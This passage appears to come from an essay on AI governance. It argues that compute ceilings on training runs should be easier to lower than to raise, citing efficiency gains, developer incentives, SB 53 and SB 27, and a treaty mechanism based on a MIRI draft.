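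The safety record of old runs becomes weaker evidence as training becomes more efficient. Two years without an accident at 10^23 FLOP show that models built with the older methods were safe. If efficiency triples each year, a new run of that size is equivalent to an old one of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Tests of recent models, and some understanding of why they can't do serious harm, would be much better grounds for raising an edge than the passage of time.

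That standard is demanding, and companies will push for a looser one. A developer just below a ceiling gains immediately if the ceiling rises, while the people who bear the risk are scattered and may not know about the proposal. Lowering a ceiling is harder because a developer may already have spent millions on a run that would become illegal. The changes to SB 53 fit this pattern, as does the tenfold gap between Biden's threshold and the EU's.

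It isn't inevitable, though. Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold, and SB 27 uses 10^25 where SB 53 used 10^26. But these are reporting thresholds and bills, and nobody has yet tried to lower the threshold for a ban that large investments depend on.

A treaty could allow for the imbalance by lowering the ceiling each year unless the council votes against it, and by requiring outside evaluators to publish test results before the ceiling rises. Emergency powers could be limited to lowering the ceiling, with each reduction staying in force until the council replaces it. Developers could finish current runs under the old limit after an ordinary reduction, but would have to stop them after an emergency one. The United States and China would each have to give up part of their veto to agree to this, and MIRI wrote its draft on the assumption that neither would.
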